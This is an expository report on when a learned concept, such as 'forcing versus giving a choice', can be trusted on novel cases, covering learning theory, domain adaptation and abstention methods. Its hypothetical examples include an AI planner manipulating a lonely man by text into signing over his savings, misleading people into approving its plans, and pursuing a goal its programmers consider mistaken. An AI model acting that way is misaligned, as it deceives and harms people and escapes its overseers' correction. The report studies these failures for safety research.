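# When can a learned concept be trusted on cases unlike its training data? Assumptions beyond statistical learning theory

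## The question and the terms it uses

In concept learning, a branch of machine learning, a system uses examples that people have labelled to learn a rule for sorting cases. Spam filters learn "spam" this way, and many designers of AI systems would like to teach "harm", "consent" and "manipulation" the same way. Mathematical learning theory gives conditions under which such a rule will do well on new cases, mainly that they come from the same source as the examples. A system that acts in the world will also meet cases unlike any of its examples, and whether people have good reason to trust the rule on those cases depends on what else they are willing to assume.

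Suppose engineers want an AI system to check whether its own plans force people into something or give them a choice, and to treat the two kinds differently. They collect and label thousands of descriptions of plans. Evicting a family at gunpoint counts as forcing, and offering to buy their house counts as giving a choice. The system learns to reproduce the labels, even on examples the engineers held back for testing. Later it considers a plan to spend several weeks sending a lonely man messages that misrepresent what his friends think of him, until he signs over his savings. Nobody touches or threatens him, and he presses the "agree" button himself. Most people would not call this a free choice. But the training examples contained no manipulation by text, and the rule "forcing means physical force or the threat of it" fits every label as well as the rule the engineers had in mind.

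### Basic terms

A *concept* is a rule that sorts cases. If X is the set of all possible plans, a concept is a function h that gives each plan in X the value 1 (forcing) or 0 (giving a choice). The *intended concept*, h\*, is the rule the engineers want, including how it classifies plans they never considered, such as the messages to the lonely man. The *learned concept* is the rule the system has acquired.

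The learner picks its rule from a *hypothesis class* H, the set of rules available to it. A problem is *realizable* if h\* is in H. If the system represents plans only by the physical movements they involve, no rule in H can pick out deceit, so the problem is not realizable and more examples will not help. The *version space* is the set of hypotheses in H that agree with every label seen so far. In the example, it contains both the intended concept and the physical-force rule.

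Training cases are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when every case is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of training cases and the distribution of cases met in use. It can occur even when every case in use is of a familiar kind. For example, if one plan in a hundred involved a written contract during training and one in ten does in use, the distribution has shifted.

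A *novel edge case* is a case that was very rare or impossible in training and on which hypotheses that fit the training data can disagree. A plan to hold someone captive with a device invented yesterday is new, but it may not be a novel edge case, because quite possibly every rule in the version space counts it as forcing. The manipulative messages do qualify, since they are new and rules in the version space disagree about them.

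### Where the question came from

An early and influential statement of the worry is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), *Magical Categories*. He was answering Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 had proposed machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, with the result then hard-wired as the values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would hardly fail at a discrimination that any human finds trivial. (He has since given up the proposal.)

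The post retells a story in which the US Army wants a neural network that spots camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each group, and test it on the rest. It classifies all the test photographs correctly. The Pentagon then runs its own tests and finds that the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy weather from sunny weather.

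Yudkowsky had heard several versions of the story but never found an original source, and he warns that it "might or might not be fact". It is therefore not evidence of how often networks fail this way, but it does illustrate a logical point. The researchers were right to hold photographs back, and testing on them showed that the network had not merely memorised its training set. The test could not rule out the weather rule, because clouds and tanks also went together in the held-back photographs. A tank in sunshine was a novel edge case, and no number of further photographs from the same collection would have exposed the problem.

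He adds a counting argument. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept can include or exclude each picture, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A learner equally open to all of them would need a label for every possible picture. Anything that learns from fewer labels must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in leaning towards some concepts over others. The right answer depends on what the designers want, which the learner's bias may not match. If the training data contain smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the data perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes those faces.

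The counting argument alone cannot show that a learned concept will fail, because it applies equally to "tree" and "cat". Machines learn these well enough to be useful, so their biases must often suit human purposes. Yudkowsky's more specific point concerns *value-laden* concepts, whose boundaries depend on what people care about. Someone sorting artworks may count the Mona Lisa as smiling, but someone who wants a machine to make people smile will not accept a painted or sculpted face. The boundary depends on the purpose, so the pixels alone cannot determine it. He concludes that designers must go beyond induction from labelled examples. His argument does not fully support this conclusion, because it leaves open how the biases of real learners extend such concepts. Some readers objected at the time that intelligence largely consists in forming reliable abstractions, so a very capable system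 should be able to tell happy people from smiley faces.

The same disagreement returned in 2015, when Richard Loosemore posted a version of his paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) on the discussion site LessWrong. The paper argued that scenarios in which a well-meant AI does something monstrous are logically incoherent. In the comments, Loosemore sketched a safeguard in which the AI would check whether each plan gives people choices or forces them. If it forces them, the AI would consult everyone, and a single objection would veto the plan. His main critic there appears to have been Jessica Taylor, a computer scientist and former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posted as jessicat.

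The manipulation case comes from Taylor's reply. She wrote that the distinction between choice and force would have to count psychological manipulation as force, "even though it can be done with only text". An advanced system might well have a concept that does this, but it might also have others that match the human distinction on many examples and differ from it in important ways, so somebody has to pick out the right one. Loosemore denied that manipulation was really an edge case. He argued that manipulation is tied to deception and deception to harm, and that a system built from many weak constraints would use these ties to classify it correctly.

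She also pointed out that the consultation itself is risky. If the system searches for plans that people will say they understand once it has explained them, a hard enough search will find explanations that mislead people into approving, because people are easy to manipulate. This is *search pressure*, the effect of a planner, adversary or training process that looks for cases where the learned concept gives a desired verdict, and so finds the concept's errors more often than chance would.

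Taylor said that when thinking about safe AI, she used the assumptions of statistical learning theory, which guard against certain kinds of overfitting (fitting the accidents of the training set) but guarantee nothing about novel edge cases. She called the theory "certainly too pessimistic" but knew of no less pessimistic account of concept learning that she trusted. She thought it was worth finding assumptions that were more optimistic and still justified, and this report's question comes from that problem.

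Several candidate assumptions came up in the exchange. Concepts might be small probabilistic programs assembled from a library of simpler ones. Different learners might converge on the same concepts, in which case "psychological manipulation" would be a natural category that a machine finds for itself. Loosemore's weak constraints might rarely fail together. Or a system might earn trust by working without mishap through a series of changes in context. Taylor thought much of the disagreement was about whether learners converge, and she left open how much convergence weakens as a concept becomes more value-laden.

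### What "more optimistic" means

An assumption is weaker than another if it excludes fewer possibilities, and a theory is more optimistic than another if it lets people conclude more. There is a short argument against hoping for a theory that has weaker assumptions and is also more optimistic about novel cases.

Let A be the set of plans that manipulate people by text, and suppose that plans in A have probability zero in training. Suppose also that H contains both the intended concept and a second concept that agrees with it everywhere except on A, where it gives the opposite label. The training data look the same whichever concept supplies the labels, so the learner behaves the same way. On any plan in A, its answer is right under one concept and wrong under the other. If it must answer, its probability of error is therefore at least one half under at least one of them, so no guarantee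 that covers both concepts can bound the error probability on A below one half.

Standard statistical learning theory requires the data to be i.i.d. but assumes almost nothing about which concept in the class is true. Its guarantees cover both the intended concept and the perverse twin, and in this sense it is pessimistic. Saying anything useful about A requires some way to choose between the two. One way is to assume something about the concept, for instance that the true one is simpler. Another is to assume something about the learner, for instance that its errors come from many independent sources. A third is to assume that the system can ask a person for help. Each approach relaxes the requirement that future cases resemble past ones but adds another assumption, which has to be justified.

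### Three ways to fail

Better assumptions about concept learning address only some of what can go wrong with the messages to the lonely man.

The system may lack the intended concept and have learned "physical force or the threat of it" instead. It then classifies the messages as free choice and sends them on that basis. The tank story illustrates this failure.

The system may also have the concept and not act on it. It could correctly answer whether the messages are manipulative, yet not use that answer when selecting its actions. A comment on Loosemore's essay, headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, argued against him that a machine could fully understand that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake and still pursue it, because nothing in the goal refers to what they think. A good score on questions about manipulation is therefore evidence that a system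 has the concept, but only indirect evidence of how it will act. Designers can make a related mistake by choosing the wrong goal. Yudkowsky notes that a machine with a flawless concept of "smile" would still be a disaster if its goal were to produce smiles, since it could wire people's faces into place.

Finally, the intended concept may not settle a case. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. A machine could not learn whether ending it was murder from any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody then was in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. In the choice-and-force example, suppose the messages contain one flattering falsehood and lead the man to a decision that he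 would have reached anyway after a week's thought. The engineers may disagree about how to classify this case, or have no view until they have argued it through. If argument would bring them to agree, there is a right answer, but it is missing from the data. If it would not, there is nothing for the learned concept to match, and the sensible course is *abstention*, which means declining to classify the case or passing it to a human.

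### Four questions for any assumption

Many assumptions that improve a classifier's accuracy do nothing for the problem described here. Four questions help to sort them.

1. Does it imply anything about novel cases? An assumption can raise average accuracy on familiar plans and leave the verdict on manipulation exactly as undetermined as before. The tank detector already had a perfect score on the photographs held back for testing.

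2. Can anyone check it before deployment? A true assumption that nobody can test leaves the engineers where they were, because they cannot tell their own situation from one in which it is false. The tank researchers could have checked for the weather rule with a few photographs of tanks in sunshine, had they thought of it. For plans that no one has yet imagined, the check has to work without a list of the cases that matter.

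3. Does it plausibly hold for value-laden concepts? Evidence from "cat" or "tree" may not carry over. Those categories follow clusters of features that exist whatever anyone wants, while the line between persuasion and manipulation depends partly on what people think they owe one another.

4. Does it survive search pressure? Suppose the learned concept wrongly clears one plan in a million. For a system that draws plans at random and acts on a few hundred of them, that is a small risk. Now let a planner examine ten million independent plans and choose the one that best achieves its goal among those marked as giving people a choice. It will meet about ten wrongly cleared plans on average, and the chance that it meets none is below one in ten thousand. If manipulation works better than honest persuasion, the planner will tend to choose one of those ten. Rare errors are then little comfort unless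 they are also hard to find, or the plans they let through are of no use to the planner.

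## What statistical learning theory guarantees, and where it stops

Statistical learning theory derives a guarantee about unlabelled cases from a good score on labelled examples. The simplest version takes a few lines of algebra, which show where the guarantee stops covering novel edge cases.

### The guarantee for a finite class

Suppose H is finite and contains the intended concept h\*. The engineers draw n plans independently from a distribution D and label them correctly. The learner outputs any hypothesis that fits all n labels. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it misclassifies a fresh plan from D. The engineers choose a tolerable error ε and a tolerable probability δ of an unlucky sample.

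Take one bad hypothesis, meaning one whose error is above ε. It classifies a single random plan correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all n plans right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

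n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis left in the version space has error at most ε.

The size of H matters because the more hypotheses it contains, the more likely it is that a poor one fits the training data well by luck. The textbook *Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) compares hypotheses to archers. If each archer in a mostly poor crowd takes one trial shot, and someone picks an archer for a competition based on those shots, they will probably pick a poor one who happened to hit the bullseye.

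However, guarding against luck takes relatively few examples. Let H contain 2^100 hypotheses, about as many as 100-bit strings can describe, and let ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Then ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) about 6.9, and dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 7,600 examples. Doubling the class, which already has more than 10^30 members, would add only about 70 examples.

Suppose that one in a million plans in D involves manipulation by text. A sample of 7,600 plans then has a more than 99 per cent chance of containing none of them. Misclassifying every such plan adds only one millionth to a learned concept's error, and the theorem allows an error ten thousand times larger. To guarantee that the concept gets at least half of these plans right, the engineers would need an ε of one in two million, which requires about 150 million labelled plans. If manipulation by text has probability zero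 in D, no sample is large enough. The guarantee also covers only plans drawn from D, not plans that a planner finds by searching for the one that best serves its goal.

If H lacks the intended concept, or some labels are wrong, a similar bound still holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every hypothesis exceeds its error on the sample by no more than √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/2n). In the example, keeping this gap to 0.01 requires about 385,000 labels. *Structural Risk Minimization*, a forum post, applies this bound to moral questions. The learner receives thought experiments labelled with the correct decisions and selects a policy from a finite set. The bound gives a reason to limit the number of policies it considers. The author concedes that the bound assumes the training problems look like the later ones, and that this "does not really make sense" for moral problems.

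A commenter on that post proposed using a statistical test to check whether new problems come from the training distribution, and asking a human to label them if the test suggests they don't. This could catch a broad change in the kind of plans the system handles. But the test needs enough new cases to detect a difference, and one manipulative plan among thousands of ordinary ones would barely affect the result.

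### Infinite classes

Many useful classes are infinite, so ln|H| gives no finite bound. Theorists replace it with the *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of cases that H can label in every possible way. Suppose each plan has a pressure score, and each rule in H labels a plan "forcing" if its score is above some threshold t and "choice" otherwise, with one rule for every value of t. Any single plan is labeled "forcing" by some rules and "choice" by others. But no rule labels the lower-scoring of two plans "forcing" and the higher-scoring one "choice", so H has VC dimension 1 even though it contains infinitely many rules.

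For i.i.d. data, people can learn a class of yes-or-no rules to any desired accuracy exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples they need grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. Pathak, in a comment on LessWrong, calls this the central theorem of the field and points out that the definition of VC dimension doesn't involve the number of parameters. It depends on how many different behaviours the class can produce. A rule with one adjustable number a, such as "forcing means that sin(ax) is positive", has infinite VC dimension, because a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

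VC dimension extends the guarantee to many more classes, but the guarantee still bounds only the average error over D, so it has the same limits for manipulation by text.

### Learning without a fixed distribution

*Online learning* drops the i.i.d. assumption. The learner receives cases one at a time, classifies each, and then finds out the correct label. The cases can come in any order, and an adversary may choose them.

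In this setting, the *halving algorithm* gives each case the verdict of the majority of the version space. When that verdict is wrong, at least half of the version space was wrong, and the algorithm discards every hypothesis that erred. If H starts with 2^100 members, at most 2^(100 − k) remain after k mistakes. The algorithm never discards the intended concept, so it can make at most log₂|H| = 100 mistakes, however long the sequence.

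The *Littlestone dimension* of a class is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner. For a finite class it is at most log₂|H|, but for an infinite class it can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1. Thresholds on a real-valued pressure score are an example. The adversary can keep presenting a plan whose score is halfway between the highest score known to be "choice" and the lowest known to be "forcing", and call the learner's answer wrong each time. Some threshold always fits the labels given so far, so the adversary can force mistakes indefinitely.

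If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the number of mistakes stays bounded even when a planner searches for plans that the learner wrongly clears. In the example, the planner can find at most 100 such plans, provided that somebody corrects the learner after each one. But the bound does not limit when the mistakes occur, so the learner might classify a million familiar plans correctly and make its first mistake on the messages to the lonely man.

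In *Handling adversarial errors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2016) explained that the mistake bound depends on continued corrections. If engineers train a system for a month and then release it without further training, the bound no longer applies, and the system may repeat the same error indefinitely. If people check a random 1 per cent of its decisions, they catch on average one in every 100 bad decisions, so a bound of ten counted mistakes allows about a thousand bad decisions.

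Christiano also described a training scheme that a single error can ruin. An AI answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, a trainer asks the same question about each half of the range and rewards the AI if the three answers are consistent. The trainer then picks one half at random and repeats the procedure until the question is about a single number, which the trainer can check by hand. An AI that is wrong only about whether 1 is prime can give consistent answers at every step before that and still get the original question wrong. The trainer discovers the error only if the random choices lead to the number 1, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000. Christiano concluded that the learner has to focus on the cases most likely to be surprising.

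### Choosing the questions

*Active learning* does this by letting the learner choose which cases people label. Suppose four definitions of forcing are left in the version space: physical force only; force or threats; force, threats or deceit; and any influence at all. The learner first picks the case of lying to someone to get a signature. People label it as forcing, which eliminates the two narrowest definitions. The learner then picks a case of honest advice. People label it as not forcing, which eliminates the broadest definition and leaves only "force, threats or deceit".

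If every question splits the version space in half, 100 questions are enough to single out one hypothesis among 2^100, compared with 7,600 random examples to get within 1 per cent. More importantly, the questions can describe plans that nobody has ever carried out, so people can correct the learner before it acts. If H contains the intended concept and people answer correctly, the one remaining hypothesis is right on every case, including novel ones. Occasional wrong answers lengthen the process but need not make it fail.

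There may be no question that eliminates half of the remaining rules. Suppose the candidates are a base rule h and, for each possible plan x, a rule that agrees with h everywhere except on x. With a million possible plans, there are a million and one rules, which 20 perfect halvings would reduce to one. But if h is the intended concept, asking about a plan x eliminates only the rule that differs from h on x. The learner therefore has to ask about all million plans before it can be sure of h.

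This class is among the easiest to learn by the measures used so far. Its VC dimension and Littlestone dimension are both 1, and the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on it. But if the intended concept has an exception, that mistake is on the exceptional plan.

Rich hypothesis classes contain many such families. If H consists of all computer programs up to some generous length, then for almost every short program it also contains copies with "except in case x" added. A learner could treat the base rule as more probable because it is shorter, but that assumption about the intended concept needs its own defence. The engineers could instead choose a narrower class that questions can split evenly, but this raises the risk of excluding the intended concept, in which case no series of questions can find it.

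### When the distribution changes

Engineers sometimes have partial knowledge of how the cases in use will differ from the training cases. They may, for instance, have a pile of new plans that nobody has labelled yet. The theory of *domain adaptation* deals with this situation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved its best-known bound. Write S for the training distribution and T for the distribution in use, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error of a hypothesis h on each. Then every h in H satisfies

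ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the probability that two hypotheses give different labels can change between S and T. It is twice the largest such change over all pairs of hypotheses in H. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S(g) + ε_T(g) that any single hypothesis g in H achieves. It is large when no hypothesis in H has low error under both S and T.

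To prove the bound, let g be the hypothesis that achieves λ. The hypothesis h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(g) plus their rate of disagreement under T. That rate is at most ½d(S, T) higher than the rate under S. Under S, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens with probability at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(g). Adding these up gives the bound.

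This improves on the i.i.d. guarantee because shifts that make no difference to any pair of rules do not affect it. If the plans in use have longer sentences but otherwise resemble the training plans, and no rule in H depends on sentence length, the divergence is zero. For classes of finite VC dimension, engineers can also estimate the divergence without new labels. In essence, they train a classifier to tell training cases from cases in use, and the less accurate the best such classifier is, the smaller the divergence. They cannot estimate λ this way because it includes an error rate on T.

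Novel edge cases are exactly the cases that make the bound large. Suppose H contains both the intended concept, so λ is zero, and the physical-force rule. The two rules disagree only on plans that manipulate by text. If such plans make up one in a million cases in training and one in ten in use, then ½d(S, T) is at least about 0.1, and the bound allows a learned concept that is wrong about all of them. If every plan in use manipulates by text, the bound allows an error of 100 per cent.

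A better proof would not help much. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that people hope will let a concept carry over: the two distributions of unlabelled cases are similar, some hypothesis in the class has low error on both, and the correct label for any given case is the same in training and in use. The last, called *covariate shift*, is a natural assumption about forcing, since a plan that counts as forcing during training still counts as forcing afterwards. The theorems show that covariate shift is too weak to replace either of the others. Even when it holds, if the distributions differ too much or no hypothesis does well on both, every learning algorithm without labels from T fails on some problems. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the learner's error can then exceed one half with probability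 greater than one half.

The choice-and-force example illustrates both kinds of failure. When manipulative messages make the distributions differ, a learner that reads them without labels cannot tell whether the physical-force rule or the intended concept is right. The other failure can occur in the system that represents plans only by physical movements. Suppose people send honest messages in training and deceitful ones with the same movements in use. No rule in H can tell the two kinds apart, so the divergence is zero and a test for distribution shift detects no shift. The learner misclassifies every message in use despite its perfect score in training.

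A common remedy is to reweight the training examples so that the kinds of case that are common in use count for more. Ben-David and colleagues show that two problems can have identical training data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result for one and badly damages it for the other. And when the relevant kind of plan never appears in training, there are no examples of it to reweight.

Unlabelled data can sometimes reduce the need for labels. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) studies problems in which the class is small and contains a perfect rule for the new distribution, and the two distributions are strongly related. Even then, the total number of cases the learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible cases grows. But in some settings most of these can be unlabelled cases from the new distribution,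 which are often easy to collect, and the number of labels needed falls to roughly what ordinary learning requires. This can help an engineer who is able to collect many plans of the new kind in advance, but it offers little protection against a kind of plan that no one has thought of.

### Is the theory too pessimistic?

On familiar data, strong evidence supports Taylor's complaint that statistical learning theory is too pessimistic. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-classification neural networks after replacing the correct labels in the training set with random ones. The networks easily learned the random labels but did no better than chance on new images, because the labels were unrelated to the images. With the correct labels, networks of the same size, trained in the same way, did well on new images.

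A worst-case bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples must hold for both real and random labels. Since the class contains a good fit even for random labels, the bound cannot guarantee much better than chance accuracy on new examples with real labels. The observed success must depend on something else, such as a match between the structure of real images and the functions that training tends to find. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that a low-capacity class is sufficient for good performance on new data but not necessary. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) still described the field as lacking a satisfactory explanation.

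Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than guessing. Standard bounds are usually vacuous for large language models, which have billions of parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that bounds can be vacuous even when the model is fixed and people only search for a good prompt, because there are so many possible prompts.

The derivation for finite classes gave each hypothesis an equal share of the failure probability δ, but unequal shares can give a better bound. Suppose the engineers fix in advance a code that describes each hypothesis h in C(h) bits, and give h a share proportional to 2^(−C(h)), so that hypotheses with shorter descriptions get larger shares. Then roughly C(h) × ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the bound. If training produces a network with a short description, the bound gives a useful guarantee for it, however many other networks the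 class contains.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to language models with billions of parameters. They studied fine-tuning in which a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on the model's code. The pretrained model stays fixed, so only the description of the change to it counts. They trained a large-capacity teacher, trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and then rounded those numbers. The students' changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers', and the students kept 84–97 per cent of the teachers' performance.

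The guarantee depends heavily on how much the change to the model can be compressed. With 10,000 training prompts, δ = 0.001 and many sampled answers per prompt, their formula subtracts about 7 percentage points from the measured accuracy if the change takes 100 bits to describe. If it takes 10 million bits, the formula subtracts far more than 100 points, which leaves no useful guarantee. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, their guaranteed accuracies were 9–51 per cent above those of the original models and within 6–11 per cent of what the fine-tuned models actually scored.

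Bounds for predicting text are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the tens of thousands of internal features a model uses instead of its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the resulting guarantee from 200,000 calibration samples was a loss of at most 14.84 bits. This is only slightly better than the 15.62 bits from random guessing, and the model's measured loss was 7.37 bits. With 32,000 samples, the guarantee for GPT-2 Small was worse than guessing, but the one for the larger Gemma-2B was still useful.

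These results weaken the objection that such bounds are too pessimistic about familiar data, and future bounds may weaken it further. They do not help with manipulation by text, because they still concern average performance on the distribution the sample came from. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for a different distribution, but it requires labelled cases from that distribution. If the engineers fixed the model without looking at those cases, the guarantee comes from testing the model on them and does not depend on compression. The paper leaves environments that change between training and deployment to future work.

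Success on familiar data also doesn't show that a network has the right inductive bias for unfamiliar data. A bias towards short descriptions would explain why a network learns "forcing" well enough to classify ordinary plans, but the physical-force rule is also short, so the same bias could lead the network to learn that rule instead.

"Too pessimistic" is therefore a better description of the classical bounds on familiar cases than of the theory's lack of any guarantee on novel ones. A guarantee on novel cases requires further assumptions, and Christiano doubted in 2016 that anyone would find them. He saw no good candidates, suspected fundamental obstacles, and preferred to look for systems that could survive a small number of errors at the worst possible times.

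## Abstaining where the data leave the answer open

If a learner must classify every plan, it cannot be reliable on plans that the hypotheses in its version space classify differently. It can do much better if it may abstain, assuming only that the hypothesis class contains the intended concept and that this concept stays the same between training and use. The cases can come from anywhere, including an adversary.

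### Answering only when every remaining rule agrees

A heating system might learn which room temperatures its owner finds comfortable. Its designers assume that these form an interval [a, b] with unknown ends. The owner has called 18, 20 and 23 degrees comfortable, and 12 and 29 degrees uncomfortable. Every interval in the version space, meaning every interval that fits these labels, includes all temperatures from 18 to 23 and excludes those at or below 12 and at or above 29. The system therefore gives an answer for these temperatures. It abstains between 12 and 18 and between 23 and 29, where some of the intervals include a given temperature and others exclude it.

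If the intended concept is an interval, the system never gives a wrong answer, because the intended concept is always among the rules that have to agree. This holds for a room at 45 degrees even if no room in training was that hot. Search pressure does no harm either, since there are no errors to find.

The learner rarely abstains on cases drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Suppose the owner labels 1,000 temperatures from one distribution, and a 1,001st comes from the same distribution. Each of the 1,001 was equally likely to come last. If at least one is comfortable, at most four of them would have caused an abstention in last place: the lowest and highest comfortable temperatures and the nearest uncomfortable one on each side. The chance of abstaining is therefore at most 4 in 1,001. An adversary, however, can force abstentions indefinitely by always presenting the middle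 of a gap between known comfortable and uncomfortable temperatures, such as 15 degrees and then 16.5.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this idea into a general framework called *KWIK* learning. The environment picks the intended concept from H and presents cases in any order. For each case, the learner either answers or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it sees the label. The run fails if any answer is wrong. The learner must keep the probability of failure below δ and the number of "I don't know"s below a fixed bound.

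For a finite class with correct labels, the unanimity rule achieves this. Every abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to stop it. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times, although more than a million groups could turn up.

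For a larger class of 2^100 hypotheses, the halving algorithm makes at most 100 mistakes, but the bound for the unanimity rule is more than 10^30 abstentions. The actual counts can also be far apart. In the earlier class, which contains a base rule and a million variants that each differ from it on a single plan, halving makes at most one mistake. If the base rule is the intended concept, the unanimity rule abstains once on each of the million plans.

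Some infinite classes are easy, however. Suppose the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. A road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2, whatever the weights are, so the learner can answer for a kind of road that nobody has travelled. It still has to abstain on (0, 0, 1). With d features and exact observations, d abstentions are enough. The learner can answer for so many new roads because its designers made the strong assumption that cost is a weighted sum of the features. Nobody has a comparably simple formula for manipulation.

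### Ambiguity identification and conservative concepts

After the 2015 exchange, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up this approach in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. One of the paper's eight research problems is *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means training a system to detect cases that the training data leave underdetermined and to ask a person about them. In the paper's version of the tank story, a network must distinguish American from Soviet tanks, and all the American ones were photographed under cloud. A KWIK learner with both "tank type" and "brightness" among its hypotheses would abstain on a bright picture of an American tank.

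They wanted guarantees that a system eventually makes no significant mistakes, which rules out several standard tools. *Conformal prediction*, for example, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time, under an assumption only slightly weaker than i.i.d. data. Even if this guarantee held without that assumption, one error in twenty would be far too many. KWIK learning offers the right kind of guarantee, but efficient algorithms exist only for simple classes.

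A second problem on the list, *conservative concepts*, concerns systems that create things. Suppose a machine learns "screwdriver" from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples, and then has to make one. The simplest rule that fits may admit absurdly tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 originals, which the machine cannot copy exactly. Taylor and colleagues suggest making something that is unambiguously a screwdriver. In the choice-and-force example, the planner could use only plans that every remaining rule classifies as giving a choice. The messages to the lonely man would not qualify, because some rules in the version space classify them as forcing.

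The forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* proposes a way to avoid edge cases without a version space. A machine learns the distribution b of ordinary burritos and then makes burritos from another distribution, f. If no burrito is more than 2^u times as likely under f as under b, f has u "bits of unnaturalness". For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm under f is at most 2^u times that under b. With three bits, a machine-made burrito is on average at most eight times as harmful as an ordinary one. The method requires that ordinary burritos be safe and that the machine learn their distribution well, but the machine needs no correct rule for telling good burritos from bad. The post also describes two drawbacks. Any new way of making burritos looks unnatural, so the machine may be unable to do anything new, and a long series of slightly unnatural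 burritos can be very unnatural as a whole.

In a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor described a Bayesian version of ambiguity identification. The system has a prior Q over possible concepts but doesn't know the true prior P. It should do almost as well, on average over P, as if it knew P. This is hopeless if P and Q can differ without limit, so she added a "grain of truth" assumption that whatever is likely under P is also reasonably likely under Q. For example, if Q is a mixture in which P has a weight of 1 per cent, nothing can be more than 100 times as likely under P as under Q. If the system then chooses a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster under Q, the chance under P is at most one in ten thousand. Taylor reported only initial results, which suggested that a system could avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings.

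### Looking at the new cases first

KWIK learning makes no use of the fact that most cases may be ordinary. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a way to use it. Their learner receives n labelled cases from a training distribution P and n unlabelled cases from the distribution in use, Q, which may be anything. It outputs a rule h and a set S of cases on which it is willing to use h. In *PQ learning*, the following has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

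(probability that a case from P is outside S) + (probability that a case from Q is in S and h is wrong about it) ≤ ε.

The definition limits abstentions on P because no limit on Q is possible in general. If every plan in use is of an unfamiliar kind, the learner may have to abstain on all of them. But the abstention rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of cases.

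Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Find a rule h in H that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another rule c in H that agrees with h on every training case and disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted new cases as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of all the new cases, reject every case on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on whatever remains.

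Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new cases and the algorithm still accepted them, step 2 would find enough disagreement to continue, because the intended concept is one of the rules that c can be. Since the algorithm never rejects a training case, it seldom rejects fresh cases that resemble the training cases.

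Suppose h is the physical-force rule and ε is 2 per cent. If 5 per cent of the new plans manipulate by text, Rejectron cannot stop until it has rejected most of those manipulative plans. If only 1 per cent do, it may stop immediately and classify all the manipulative plans as giving a choice.

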